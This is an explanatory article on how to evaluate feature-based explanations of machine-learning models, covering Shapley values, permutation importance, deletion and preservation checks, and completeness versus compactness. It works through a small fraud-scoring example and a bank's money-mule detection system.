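# Completeness and compactness of feature-based explanations: removing top-ranked features, and the effect of redundant ones

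## Feature rankings and a worked example

A feature-based explanation ranks the inputs of a machine-learning model by how much each one contributed to the model's output. A common check is to remove the top-ranked inputs one at a time and count how many can be removed before the output changes. People use this count to judge whether the explanation covers what drives the output (completeness) and whether it is short (compactness). How well the count supports either judgement depends on what the ranking measures.

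A feature is one input column of a model. In a table with one row per customer, for example, a feature could be the customer's total spending last month. For each row, the model computes a score, a single number that measures how strongly the row resembles the cases the model is meant to find. The bank opens a case if the score is at or above a decision threshold, and otherwise does nothing.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system of this kind at the Singapore bank OCBC. It looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. The model uses 280 features per customer, mostly counts, sums and similar summaries of transactions over the past 7 to 180 days, and its score is a probability. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases each week, and the analysts have time for about 100. The bank set the threshold at 0.8.

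For each flagged case, an explanation method gives all 280 features an attribution, a number for that feature's contribution to the customer's score. The system keeps the ten features with the largest absolute attributions and drops the other 270 before the analyst reads anything. It passes those ten to a language model, which writes a short account of the red flags. A typical entry compares the money that came in over the last week with the customer's 180-day level and has an attribution of +0.34. Zhang and colleagues chose ten as a compromise between giving the narrative enough context and keeping the prompt short enough for reliable writing.

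### A fraud model with three columns

Three columns are few enough to check by hand. Suppose a bank scores its customers for fraud like this:

$$\text{score} = 2.0 \times \text{spending level} + 0.8 \times \text{night-time share} + 0.6 \times \text{newness of account}$$

Night-time share is the fraction of a customer's transactions that fall at night. The bank standardises each input by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by the column's standard deviation. An input of 0 is therefore average, and an input of 1 is one standard deviation above average. The bank flags anyone who scores 1.65 or more.

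Customer A has all three inputs at 1, so the score is 2.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 3.4, well over the threshold. Dividing that score among the features requires a baseline for comparison, which here is the average customer, with every input at 0 and a score of 0. Moving spending level from 0 to 1 adds 2.0 to the score, night-time share adds 0.8 and newness adds 0.6. These amounts are the attributions, and they add up to the full difference between the baseline score and 3.4. In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) explain that the larger an attribution's absolute value, the more important the feature, and that the sign is positive if the feature pulls towards the prediction and negative if it pulls against it.

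The choice of baseline can change a feature's attribution. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) take a linear model with a column for gender and set the baseline to zero in every column. A man's attribution for gender is 0 if the column codes men as 0, but −10 if it codes men as 1 and the weights are changed to keep the model's predictions the same. With the column mean as the baseline, the coding makes no difference. The fraud model's features are standardised, so their means are zero and a baseline of 0 is a mean baseline.

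### One prediction and the whole model

The attributions for customer A form a local explanation, an account of how individual features contributed to one specific output rather than a general description of the model. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026), a study of simulated mobile-money transactions, uses the word "explanation" in this sense.

Local rankings differ from customer to customer even though the model stays the same. Customer B spends close to the average amount (0.1), makes many transactions at night (1.5) and has a fairly new account (1.0). The score is 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.0, so the bank flags customer B as well. Both customers' rankings are correct, but spending level, which ranked first for customer A, ranks last for customer B, and night-time share ranks first.

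A global explanation ranks the features for the model as a whole. The usual recipe averages the absolute size of each feature's attributions over many rows:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\varphi_{ij}|$$

Here $\varphi_{ij}$ is the attribution of feature $j$ for customer $i$, and $m$ is the number of customers. The absolute value keeps positive and negative attributions from cancelling. In the fraud model they would otherwise cancel completely, since every input has a mean of zero. If the inputs are normally distributed, a standardised input has a mean absolute value of about 0.80, and the three features get global scores of about 1.60, 0.64 and 0.48.

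At OCBC, Zhang and colleagues computed this average over 400 scored customers. The customer's age ranked first at 1.31, followed by the number of accounts the customer had opened at 1.21. The top 15 of the 280 features made up about 46% of the total, and the other 265 each contributed little.

Averaging absolute values also removes the direction of an effect. *φ-Table* (2025) points out that a feature can rank high because of non-linear effects or interactions and still have no stable positive or negative relation to the output. In the OCBC model, for example, very low and very high numbers of accounts both raise the predicted risk, but an analyst cannot tell this from the entry "Number of accounts: 1.21".

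A low global score is also weaker evidence of irrelevance than it looks. Practitioners often rank features by this average and discard the lowest. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a counterexample with two features whose data points all lie on a ring. The function depends on both features, yet one of them has an attribution of exactly zero at every point of the ring. This can happen because the attribution method also evaluates the function at combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the function's behavior there can mask its behavior on the ring. The example is artificial, found with a linear program, but it rules out any general guarantee that a feature with a score near zero is irrelevant.

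### The Shapley value

In the fraud model, one can read each feature's contribution directly from the formula. This isn't possible with most models in use. In an ensemble of decision trees, such as OCBC's, the effect of one feature depends on the values of others, so "the contribution of spending level" has no single obvious meaning.

The most common answer comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, and it became a central concept in the theory of cooperative games, as Hart recounts in *Shapley Value* (2008). Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's fair share is the rise in profit when that employee joins the colleagues already present, averaged over all the groups of colleagues who might have been there. For a model, the features correspond to the employees and the output to the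 profit.

Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest sit at the baseline. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the set $S$. The fraction in front of it is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orderings.

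Two features are enough to see it work. Drop newness from the fraud model, and let the score gain an extra 1.0 whenever spending level and night-time share are both at 1 or above. For a customer with both inputs at 1, the output is 0 with neither feature present, 2.0 with spending level alone, 0.8 with night-time share alone, and 2.0 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 3.8 with both. There are two orders. If spending level goes in before night-time share, it adds 2.0. If it goes in after, it raises the output from 0.8 to 3.8 and adds 3.0. Each order has weight one half:

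$$\phi_{\text{spending}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2.0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3.8 - 0.8) = 2.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{night}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3.8 - 2.0) = 1.3$$

The two values add up to 3.8, and each feature has received half of the extra 1.0 that neither could have produced alone.

Without that extra term the order stops mattering. Spending level adds 2.0 whether it goes in before night-time share or after it, and the average of 2.0 and 2.0 is 2.0. The same holds for a linear model with any number of features. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$, value $x_i$ and baseline value $b_i$, then adding it changes the output by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ no matter which other features are already in. The bracket in the formula is then a constant, the fractions in front of it sum to 1, and

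$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

For customer A, with inputs of 1 and a baseline of 0, this gives 2.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so the attributions read off the fraud model's formula are its Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive the same result with the column mean as the baseline. They assume that the features are independent, which is rarely true of real customer data.

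Their paper also introduced SHAP, the family of methods that estimates Shapley values for models. Its main theorem is the reason to prefer Shapley values to other ways of dividing up a score. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of one effect per feature, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the effects add up to the output, a missing feature has zero effect, and a feature's effect never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

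Computation time is the main practical obstacle. The formula uses every subset of the features. Three features have 8 subsets, and 280 features have more than $10^{84}$. Estimators either sample from the subsets or exploit the structure of a particular type of model. For decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm finds exact values quickly, and both OCBC and Sharma use it. At OCBC it divides up the logarithm of the odds rather than the probability, so an analyst cannot compare the sum of the attributions with 0.8.

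### Permutation importance

Attributions describe a model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Permutation importance is instead a global measure of how much a model's error rises when only one column's values are shuffled across the rows.

$$\text{PI}_j = \text{error with column } j \text{ shuffled} - \text{error with the original data}$$

Shuffling keeps the column's values but breaks their link with the outcome. Leo Breiman proposed the measure in 2001 for random forests, a type of model that averages many decision trees. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) extended it to any model under the name "model reliance". They prefer the ratio of the two errors over their difference, so a value of 2 means shuffling doubles the error and a value of 1 means the model does not rely on the column.

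Suppose that the model is linear, the outcome equals the fraud score plus random noise, and error is the squared difference between score and outcome. Shuffling column $j$ replaces each customer's value $x_j$ with another customer's value $x'_j$, which shifts the score by $w_j(x'_j - x_j)$. The squared shift averages $2w_j^2$ times the column's variance. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) prove this for normally distributed data in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*. Standardised columns have a variance of 1, so the values for the three features are 8.0, 1.28 and 0.72.

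| Feature | Weight | Attribution, customer A | Attribution, customer B | Mean absolute attribution | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending level | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.60 | 8.0 |
| Night-time share | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Newness of account | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The two global measures rank the features in the same order, but the gaps between features differ. Spending level is two and a half times as important as night-time share by mean absolute attribution and more than six times as important by permutation importance, which uses squared error and so squares the weights.

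Permutation importance depends on both the fitted model and the measure of error. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of a Python library for machine learning, gives an example using a model of diabetes progression. The patient's sex is among the clearly important features with squared error but not with percentage error. According to the same page, a feature of low importance to a bad model may be very important to a good one.

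With three columns and a known formula, anyone can check a ranking by looking at the weights. The OCBC analysts have a list of ten features out of 280 and no formula to check it against. An obvious experiment is to remove the listed features, run the model again and see whether it still flags the customer.

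## Completeness and compactness defined

Completeness concerns whether an explanation's list of features covers what drove the model's score, and compactness concerns how short that list could have been. An analyst can check both by removing the listed features and running the model again. Researchers use both terms in several senses, so a list can be complete in one sense and badly incomplete in another.

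In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues reviewed 361 papers on explaining machine-learning models and divided explanation quality into twelve properties.

| Group | Property | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How true the explanation is to the model |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behavior it covers |
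| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | How well it separates this outcome from other possible ones |
| Content | Covariate complexity | How hard the features themselves are to understand |
| Presentation | Compactness | The size of the explanation |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organization |
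| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about certainty |
| User | Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs |
| User | Coherence | How well it fits prior knowledge and beliefs |
| User | Controllability | Whether the user can adjust or correct it |

Correctness and completeness are easy to confuse. Nauta and colleagues sum up correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". A feature list with one accurate entry is correct, but incomplete if nine other features mattered just as much.

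A later review, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), sorted the evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and classified the groups by seven properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Parsimony replaces compactness. Fidelity combines correctness and completeness, because the reviewers found them too closely linked in practice to evaluate separately. More groups measure fidelity than any other property, 18 directly and three in part. The distinction between correctness and completeness is still worth keeping for a ranked list of features, because an incorrect list needs a better explanation method, while an incomplete one may only need more entries.

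### What completeness can mean

Nauta and colleagues distinguish output-completeness, the degree to which an explanation accounts for the model's output, from reasoning-completeness, the degree to which it describes the model's internal workings.

The formula of the three-column fraud model is fully reasoning-complete, since it contains every operation the model performs. A surrogate, a simple model that copies another model's outputs without regard to how the original computes them, is at the other extreme. A list of attributions is also low in reasoning-completeness. In the two-feature model with an extra 1.0 for high spending combined with a high night-time share, the attributions were 2.5 and 1.3, and a reader can't tell from them that part of the score depends on the combination. According to Nauta and colleagues, researchers often judge reasoning-completeness only qualitatively, when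 they compare types of explanation. Measuring it requires knowing the reasoning in advance, for example by using a model simple enough to read or synthetic data that leaves the model only one way to solve the task.

A third sense, additive completeness, concerns only whether the attributions add up:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x) - f(b)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for the customer and $f(b)$ is the output for the baseline. Shapley values satisfy this equation, and so do some methods with no link to game theory. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) describes two that work backwards through a neural network from its output. DeepLift enforces the equation itself, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer.

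The sum runs over all $d$ features, but a user sees only a few of them. Suppose the bank moves to a linear model with 65 columns and keeps the threshold of 1.65 and the baseline score of 0. Customer D scores 4.0, with five features contributing 0.2 each and the other 60 contributing 0.05 each. The attributions add up to exactly 4.0, so additive completeness holds. But a screen showing the five largest attributions covers only 1.0 of the 4.0, or 25%. The 60 features not shown contribute 3.0, which is above the threshold and would flag the customer without the other five.

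OCBC's list of ten could fall short in the same way, since that model also spreads its output over many features.

A percentage of the score is a poor general measure of coverage because attributions can be negative. If a customer's attributions are 3.0, −0.8 and −0.3, the score is 1.9, and the first feature alone "covers" 158% of it. Running the model on an edited input avoids this problem.

### The deletion check and the preservation check

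Nauta and colleagues describe two such tests of output-completeness:

- **Deletion check:** remove every feature in the explanation. The decision should change.
- **Preservation check:** keep only the features in the explanation and remove all others. The decision should stay the same.

In a table, removing a feature means replacing its value. The examples below replace it with 0, the column average. They also introduce customer C, who has a spending level of 1.1, a night-time share of 2.5 and an account of average age. Each explanation lists only the top feature.

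| Customer | Score | Listed feature | Score without it | Score with it alone | Deletion check | Preservation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | Spending level | 1.4 | 2.0 | Pass | Pass |
| B | 2.0 | Night-time share | 0.8 | 1.2 | Pass | Fail |
| C | 4.2 | Spending level | 2.0 | 2.2 | Fail | Pass |

A set of features is necessary if removing it changes the decision, and sufficient if keeping it alone preserves the decision. For customer B, night-time share is necessary but not sufficient. For customer C, spending level and night-time share are each sufficient for a flag. Neither is necessary, because removing one leaves the other in place.

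In a linear model with a baseline score of 0, simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let $T$ be the customer's score, $L$ the sum of the listed attributions and $t$ the threshold. Deletion leaves a score of $T - L$ and preservation leaves $L$, so a flagged customer's explanation passes when

$$\text{deletion: } L > T - t \qquad\qquad \text{preservation: } L \ge t$$

The preservation check requires every explanation to contribute 1.65, while the deletion check requires only the margin by which the customer exceeded the threshold, which is 1.75 for customer A, 2.55 for customer C and 0.35 for customer B. Newness of account, with an attribution of 0.6, would therefore also pass the deletion check for customer B even though it ranks second, so passing that check means little when a customer barely exceeded the threshold.

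Over many inputs, each check becomes a pass rate. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, computed both rates on images of 50 invented bird species, which they assembled from five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They could remove a part cleanly, and they included birds with missing parts in the training data so that an edited image would not be unfamiliar to the model. For $N$ images,

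$$\text{PC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x'_n) = f(x_n)\bigr] \qquad \text{DC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x''_n) \neq f(x_n)\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the predicted class, $x'_n$ is the image with only the listed parts, $x''_n$ is the image without them, and a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Customers A, B and C would give two thirds on both. Such rates need a point of comparison, because editing an input can disturb the output whichever features one picks. Nauta and colleagues recommend comparing them with the results of removing or keeping random features.

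### Measures of size

The simplest measure of compactness is the number of features in the explanation. OCBC's explanations always have ten features, so this measure can't be used to compare them across customers. Counting all non-zero attributions doesn't help much, since nearly every column in a model with many columns can have a small attribution. Customer D has 65 non-zero attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues list several alternatives, including the number of attributions above a cut-off and statistics such as entropy, which need no cut-off.

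Warnecke and colleagues proposed a measure of this family in 2019, when they compared six explanation methods on neural networks for security tasks such as detecting malicious Android apps. Their reasoning was that an analyst can examine an entire image but not large sets of code features. They scaled the attributions for an input to lie between −1 and 1, made a normalised histogram $h$ of them, and defined the "mass around zero" as

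$$\text{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(x)\,dx, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

This is the share of attributions with a scaled size of at most $r$. In a sparse explanation most attributions are close to zero, so the share rises steeply at small $r$. For one malicious app, LRP produced 14 features with a scaled attribution above 0.2, while LEMNA, a method designed for security applications, produced 2,048.

The area under the MAZ curve summarizes the curve in one number. An attribution of scaled size $a$ is inside the window whenever $r \ge a$, so it adds $1 - a$ to the area before averaging, and the area equals one minus the mean scaled size. On the Android data, the area was 0.625 for LEMNA and 0.999 for Integrated Gradients, a method that accumulates the network's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

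A share of near-zero attributions also depends on how many columns the table has, which makes it a poor way to compare explanations across models. Dividing customer A's attributions by the largest gives 1, 0.4 and 0.3, for an area of 0.43. If the bank adds 97 columns that the model ignores, the area rises to 0.98, although the same three features determine the score.

The number of relevant features also depends on the cut-off. Customer D's scaled attributions are 1 for five features and 0.25 for the other 60. At a cut-off of 0.2, all 65 features count as relevant. At 0.3, only five do, although the 60 excluded features account for three quarters of the score.

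The removal count is the number of features one must remove, in ranked order, to change the decision. It is 1 for customers A and B and 2 for customer C. For customer D, removing the top five features leaves a score of 3.0. Each further removal lowers the score by 0.05, and the 28th brings it below 1.65, so the removal count is 33. Customer D's explanation therefore has a size of 5 by features listed, 5 or 65 by cut-off, and 33 by removal count.

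Unlike the other measures, the removal count depends on the order of the ranking. If a faulty method ranked customer A's features in reverse, removing newness and then night-time share would leave 2.0, and the flag would disappear only after the third removal. A high count can mean that the model's evidence is spread over many features or that the ranking is wrong.

### Both properties on the deletion curve

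The deletion curve plots the model's output against the number of features removed in ranked order. Nauta and colleagues illustrate where each property appears on the curve. Customer D's curve starts at 4.0, drops to 3.0 over the first five removals, crosses the threshold at the 33rd and reaches 0 at the 65th.

Output-completeness depends on the height of the curve after every feature in the explanation has been removed. If the decision has changed by that point, the explanation is output-complete. The deletion check uses only this point on the curve. Customer D's five-feature explanation fails the check because the curve is still at 3.0 there.

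Compactness is a position along the horizontal axis, and Nauta and colleagues allow it to be measured in two ways. It can be the number of features removed at the point of output-completeness, or the removal count, which is the number removed when the curve crosses the decision boundary. If customer A's explanation lists all three features, the first measure is 3 and the second is 1, so two of the listed features were not needed to change the decision. For customer D, the curve crosses the boundary 28 features after the list ends. As long as the curve does not rise back over the threshold, an explanation passes the deletion check exactly when its removal count is no larger than its length.

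Correctness shows in how fast the curve falls. Removing the top-ranked features should lower the output more than removing random ones.

This curve does not show the preservation check. Customer B's one-feature explanation looks ideal on it, with a length of 1 and a removal count of 1, but that feature is not enough on its own to keep the customer flagged.

### Three hard cases

An explanation that lists every input passes both checks. Deleting all its features turns the customer into the average customer, whom the model does not flag, and preserving them all changes nothing. Nauta and colleagues give the example of an explanation that shows the full input image, which is output-complete but probably has incorrect importance scores. The removal count does not reveal the problem either, because it depends on the ranking. An explanation with 280 entries has a removal count of 1 if its first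 entry is decisive.

Hesse and colleagues added a score to catch such over-complete explanations, which they call distractibility:

$$\text{distractibility} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|P_n \cap U_n|}{|U_n|}$$

$P_n$ is the set of parts in the explanation, and $U_n$ is the set of unimportant bird parts and background objects. Something is unimportant if removing it alone lowers the output by less than 5%. An explanation that lists everything contains all of $U_n$ and gets 0. The 5% threshold suits a bird with five parts, but it would work badly for customer D. Removing any one of the 60 small features lowers the score by only 1.25%, so all 60 would count as unimportant, even though together they are enough for a flag.

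The opposite case is an explanation that consists of a single correct pixel. In the fraud model, an equivalent explanation for customer A would list only newness of account. The attribution of 0.6 is accurate and the explanation could not be shorter, but it fails both checks because the score is 2.8 without the feature and 0.6 with the feature alone.

Suppose instead that the explanation lists only the customer's postcode, which the model ignores. This explanation is equally short and also fails both checks, so the checks cannot distinguish a true but partial explanation from a false one. The size of the change in output can distinguish them, because removing newness lowers the score by 0.6, matching its attribution, while removing the postcode leaves the score unchanged.

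Warnecke and colleagues warned that a method can be both sparse and inaccurate, and their Android results come close to an example. Ranking features by the network's plain gradients gave explanations almost as sparse as LRP's, with MAZ areas of 0.949 and 0.964. But when they removed the top-ranked features, the area under the deletion curve was 0.858 for plain gradients and 0.504 for LRP, where a lower area means a more accurate explanation.

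### The trade-off

Nauta and colleagues write that completeness and compactness might be considered "diametrical opposites". In a linear model with positive attributions, adding an entry to the list increases $L$, which helps with both checks, but it also makes the list longer.

The number of entries a complete explanation needs depends on the model and the customer. One entry covers 59% of customer A's score and two cover 82%. For customer D, five entries cover 25% and 33 cover 60%. The ranking is already correct, so no other ranking could improve these figures. Customer D's score has no explanation that is both short and complete, and a high removal count for that customer results from the model itself.

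A designer therefore has to decide which property to fix. OCBC fixed the length at ten features, so completeness varies from case to case. A designer could instead add features until the explanation passes the preservation check, which would take one feature for customer A, two for B, one for C and 18 for D. Hesse and colleagues tune the cut-off for an "important" part to balance their completeness checks against distractibility.

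Both reviews tend to put content before simplicity. Dembinsky and colleagues call fidelity the foundation of the evaluation and consider parsimony only after fidelity, consistency and continuity. Nauta and colleagues cite a proposal to optimize correctness and completeness without trying for simplicity, and then adapt the result to human readers. They accept any trade-off that the designer can justify. Putting content first seems right for a list that analysts will act on, because they can see that the list is long but not what it leaves out.

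### Different uses of the same words

Published scores are hard to compare because different papers use the two terms for different tests. In the web version of the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, hosted by DFKI (the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence), removing the most important features first tests correctness, and removing the least important first tests completeness. In the completeness test, the output should change little as long as only unimportant features have been removed. Each step therefore checks whether the remaining features preserve the output. For customer B, removing spending level leaves 1.8, and removing newness as well leaves 1.2. Two features are needed to keep the flag, although removing one is enough to lose it.

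The two reviews also classify the removal count differently. Nauta and colleagues use it as a measure of compactness. Dembinsky and colleagues at DFKI list it as a variant of a fidelity test and do not connect that test with parsimony. The count depends on both the ranking and how widely the model spreads its evidence, so each classification captures part of what it measures.

Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, use both words for drops in a classifier's confidence. To measure completeness, they mask the words that support the prediction, repeat the words that count against it, and record how far the confidence falls. The decision does not have to change. For compactness they make the same edits one at a time, in order of importance, and average the drops:

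$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\bigl(b(x) - b(x^{(i)})\bigr)$$

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", $b$ is the classifier's confidence, $x^{(i)}$ is the text after the first $i$ edits, and $l$ is the number of edits. If we use customer A's score instead of a confidence, the total drops after one, two and three edits are 2.0, 2.8 and 3.4, and their average is 2.73. In reverse order, the average is 1.80. The measure therefore rewards a good ranking, which Nauta and colleagues would call correctness.

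AOPC does not favour short explanations, because a longer list gets a higher "compactness" score whenever each further edit lowers the output. If customer A's explanation lists only spending level, for example, the AOPC is 2.0, lower than for the list of three. Cai and colleagues also report the average drop per edit, but they consider it biased towards methods that make few edits, because confidence can fall by at most 1 in total.

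In computer security, "completeness" can refer to the method rather than the individual explanation. Warnecke and colleagues call a method complete if it produces a usable explanation for every possible input. SHAP failed this test on one harmless Android app, where all its attributions were zero. The closest property in Dembinsky and colleagues' scheme is coverage. Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, adopt Warnecke and colleagues' definition but measure something closer to the deletion check. They vary the top-ranked features of a network-traffic record in steps of 0.1 between 0 and 1, and report the percentage of records whose predicted class changes. Any value that changes the class counts as a success, so their test is easier to pass than a deletion check with one fixed replacement value.

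### Measured size and perceived size

Compactness matters because people can take in only a limited amount of information, but none of these measures involves people. Ten entries such as "age" are easier to understand than ten ratios of last week's inflow to a 180-day level. Nauta and colleagues treat how hard features are to understand as a separate property, covariate complexity, so a count of features isn't meant to measure it. The count also doesn't measure overlap between entries, for which they list separate redundancy measures.

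The mismatch can go the other way, as when an image explanation marks thousands of pixels that a viewer sees as one patch. Dembinsky and colleagues include a measure that allows for this by taking the area of the smallest box around the marked pixels. The measure relies on pixels having neighbours, so it would not work for a customer table, whose columns have no such order.

Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that automatic scores for parsimony are useful proxies but cannot replace asking people whether an explanation helps them. Nauta and colleagues cite a stricter view, that such proxies are best suited to types of explanation that user studies have already shown to be interpretable. Of the 312 papers in their review that introduced an explanation method, 22% included a user study. In one type of user study, a human version of the preservation check, participants see an explanation and try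 to guess the model's prediction.

Critics cited by Nauta and colleagues argue that user studies are biased because participants favor simple explanations close to their expectations over those that reflect the model more accurately. Most people would probably rather read five entries about customer D than 33, but the five-entry list fails both checks.

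## How the removal test works

Removal counts such as 1 for customer A and 33 for customer D come from running the model on a series of edited rows. For a single case, the test goes like this:

1. Compute an attribution for every feature and rank the features.
2. Choose a replacement value for each column.
3. Overwrite the top-ranked feature with its replacement value and leave the rest of the row alone.
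4. Run the same model on the edited row and record the score and the decision.
5. Overwrite the next feature in the ranking, keep the earlier replacements in place, and run the model again. Stop when the decision changes if only the removal count matters, or after the last feature to get the whole deletion curve.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the features in random order, many times, and compare the results.

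The ranking normally stays fixed, though some versions of the test recompute it after each removal.

The removal count can depend on whether features are ranked by signed or absolute attribution. Suppose customer E spends less than average (−1.0), makes many transactions at night (2.4) and has a very new account (3.0). The attributions are −2.0, 1.92 and 1.8, and the score of 1.72 is just enough for a flag. In order of absolute size, spending level is removed first, which raises the score to 3.72. Removing night-time share then lowers it to 1.8, and the customer stays flagged until the third removal, so the count is 3. In signed order, night-time share is removed first, which lowers the score to −0.2 and ends the flag, so the count is 1.

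Ranking features by signed contribution is better for finding which ones supported the flag. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) rank columns this way when they test explanations of a model for tables in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*. OCBC's list of ten features uses absolute size, so an analyst would have to set aside the entries that lower the score before running the test on it.

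### Customer A in three orders

Removing spending level lowers customer A's score from 3.4 to 1.4. The customer is then no longer flagged, so the removal count is 1. The table shows the rest of the curve and adds two other removal orders.

| Features removed | Most important first | Random order, average | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 2.27 | 2.80 |
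| 2 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the least important features first, the flag survives two removals.

Three features have only six possible orders, so the random control can be computed exactly. The removal counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, for an average of 2. The attribution ranking has a count of 1, but so does one random order in three, so this is weak evidence for the ranking. A count of 1 would be much stronger evidence for a ranking of 280 features of which only one is decisive, since a random order would have a 1 in 280 chance of putting that feature first.

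The usual control is to remove features in random order, as *TabSHAP* (2026) does with tabular data. Its classifier is a language model that receives each row as text, so removing a feature means deleting its name and value from the prompt. The study compares the random order with TabSHAP's own ranking and with the SHAP ranking of a separate decision-tree model trained for the same task.

A ranking can beat random order simply because large inputs tend to have large effects. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting Earth-system models, therefore adds a control that removes the largest inputs first. In its test on Hurricane Laura, the inputs with the largest values overlapped somewhat with those that had the largest attributions. Customer B shows why the control can matter. Ordering the standardised inputs by size gives night-time share (1.5), newness (1.0) and spending level (0.1). The attributions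 give the same order, so anyone could have produced this ranking without looking at the model.

### From a curve to a number

Researchers usually reduce the deletion curve to an average. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the two most common formulas, for an input $x$ with $L$ features:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\bigr]$$

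$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(\hat{x}^{(l)})\bigr]$$

Here $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ is the input without its top $l$ features, and $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ is the input with only those features. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because the output falls quickly as features are removed, and low sufficiency, because a few features restore it. The two metrics resemble the deletion check and the preservation check, averaged over every possible list length.

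Comprehensiveness is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) from the previous section, with a zero added for the unedited input. For customer A, the added zero lowers the average from 2.73 to (0 + 2.0 + 2.8 + 3.4) / 4 = 2.05. Sufficiency is (3.4 + 1.4 + 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 1.35.

Keeping the top $l$ features is the same edit as removing the other $L - l$, so a ranking's sufficiency equals the comprehensiveness of the same ranking in reverse. Reversing a random order gives another random order, so random rankings should get the same average on both metrics. Zhou and Shah measured 0.218 and 0.212 for random rankings of the words in film reviews. In a linear model, the two metrics add up to the total difference from the baseline (2.05 + 1.35 = 3.4 for customer A), so reporting both adds no information. Reporting both can be useful only if features interact.

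Some papers average over a few points on the curve, not all of them. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compute comprehensiveness after removing 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. For customer D's 65 columns, that would mean removing 3, 6, 13 and 32 columns, and the average drop would be 1.35. The average drop over the whole curve is 2.34. These two numbers are not comparable, even though the customer, the model and the ranking are the same, because they average over different points.

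### Score change or decision change

Averages of score changes can hide large differences in removal counts. The third column of this table divides comprehensiveness by the customer's score so that customers with different scores can be compared. In a linear model with a baseline of 0, this ratio averages 0.50 when features are removed in random order.

| Customer | Comprehensiveness | Share of score | Removal count | Share of features removed |
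|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.05 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | 1.25 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 2.65 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.67 |
| D | 2.34 | 0.59 | 33 | 0.51 |

The four explanations are almost equally good by share of score, but customer D's is far longer than the others by removal count, because the decision depends on where the threshold cuts the curve. Zhou and Shah define a version of the removal count that divides by the number of features, shown in the last column. Dividing makes customer C's two removals look worse than customer D's 33. The undivided count is more useful to an analyst who has to read the list.

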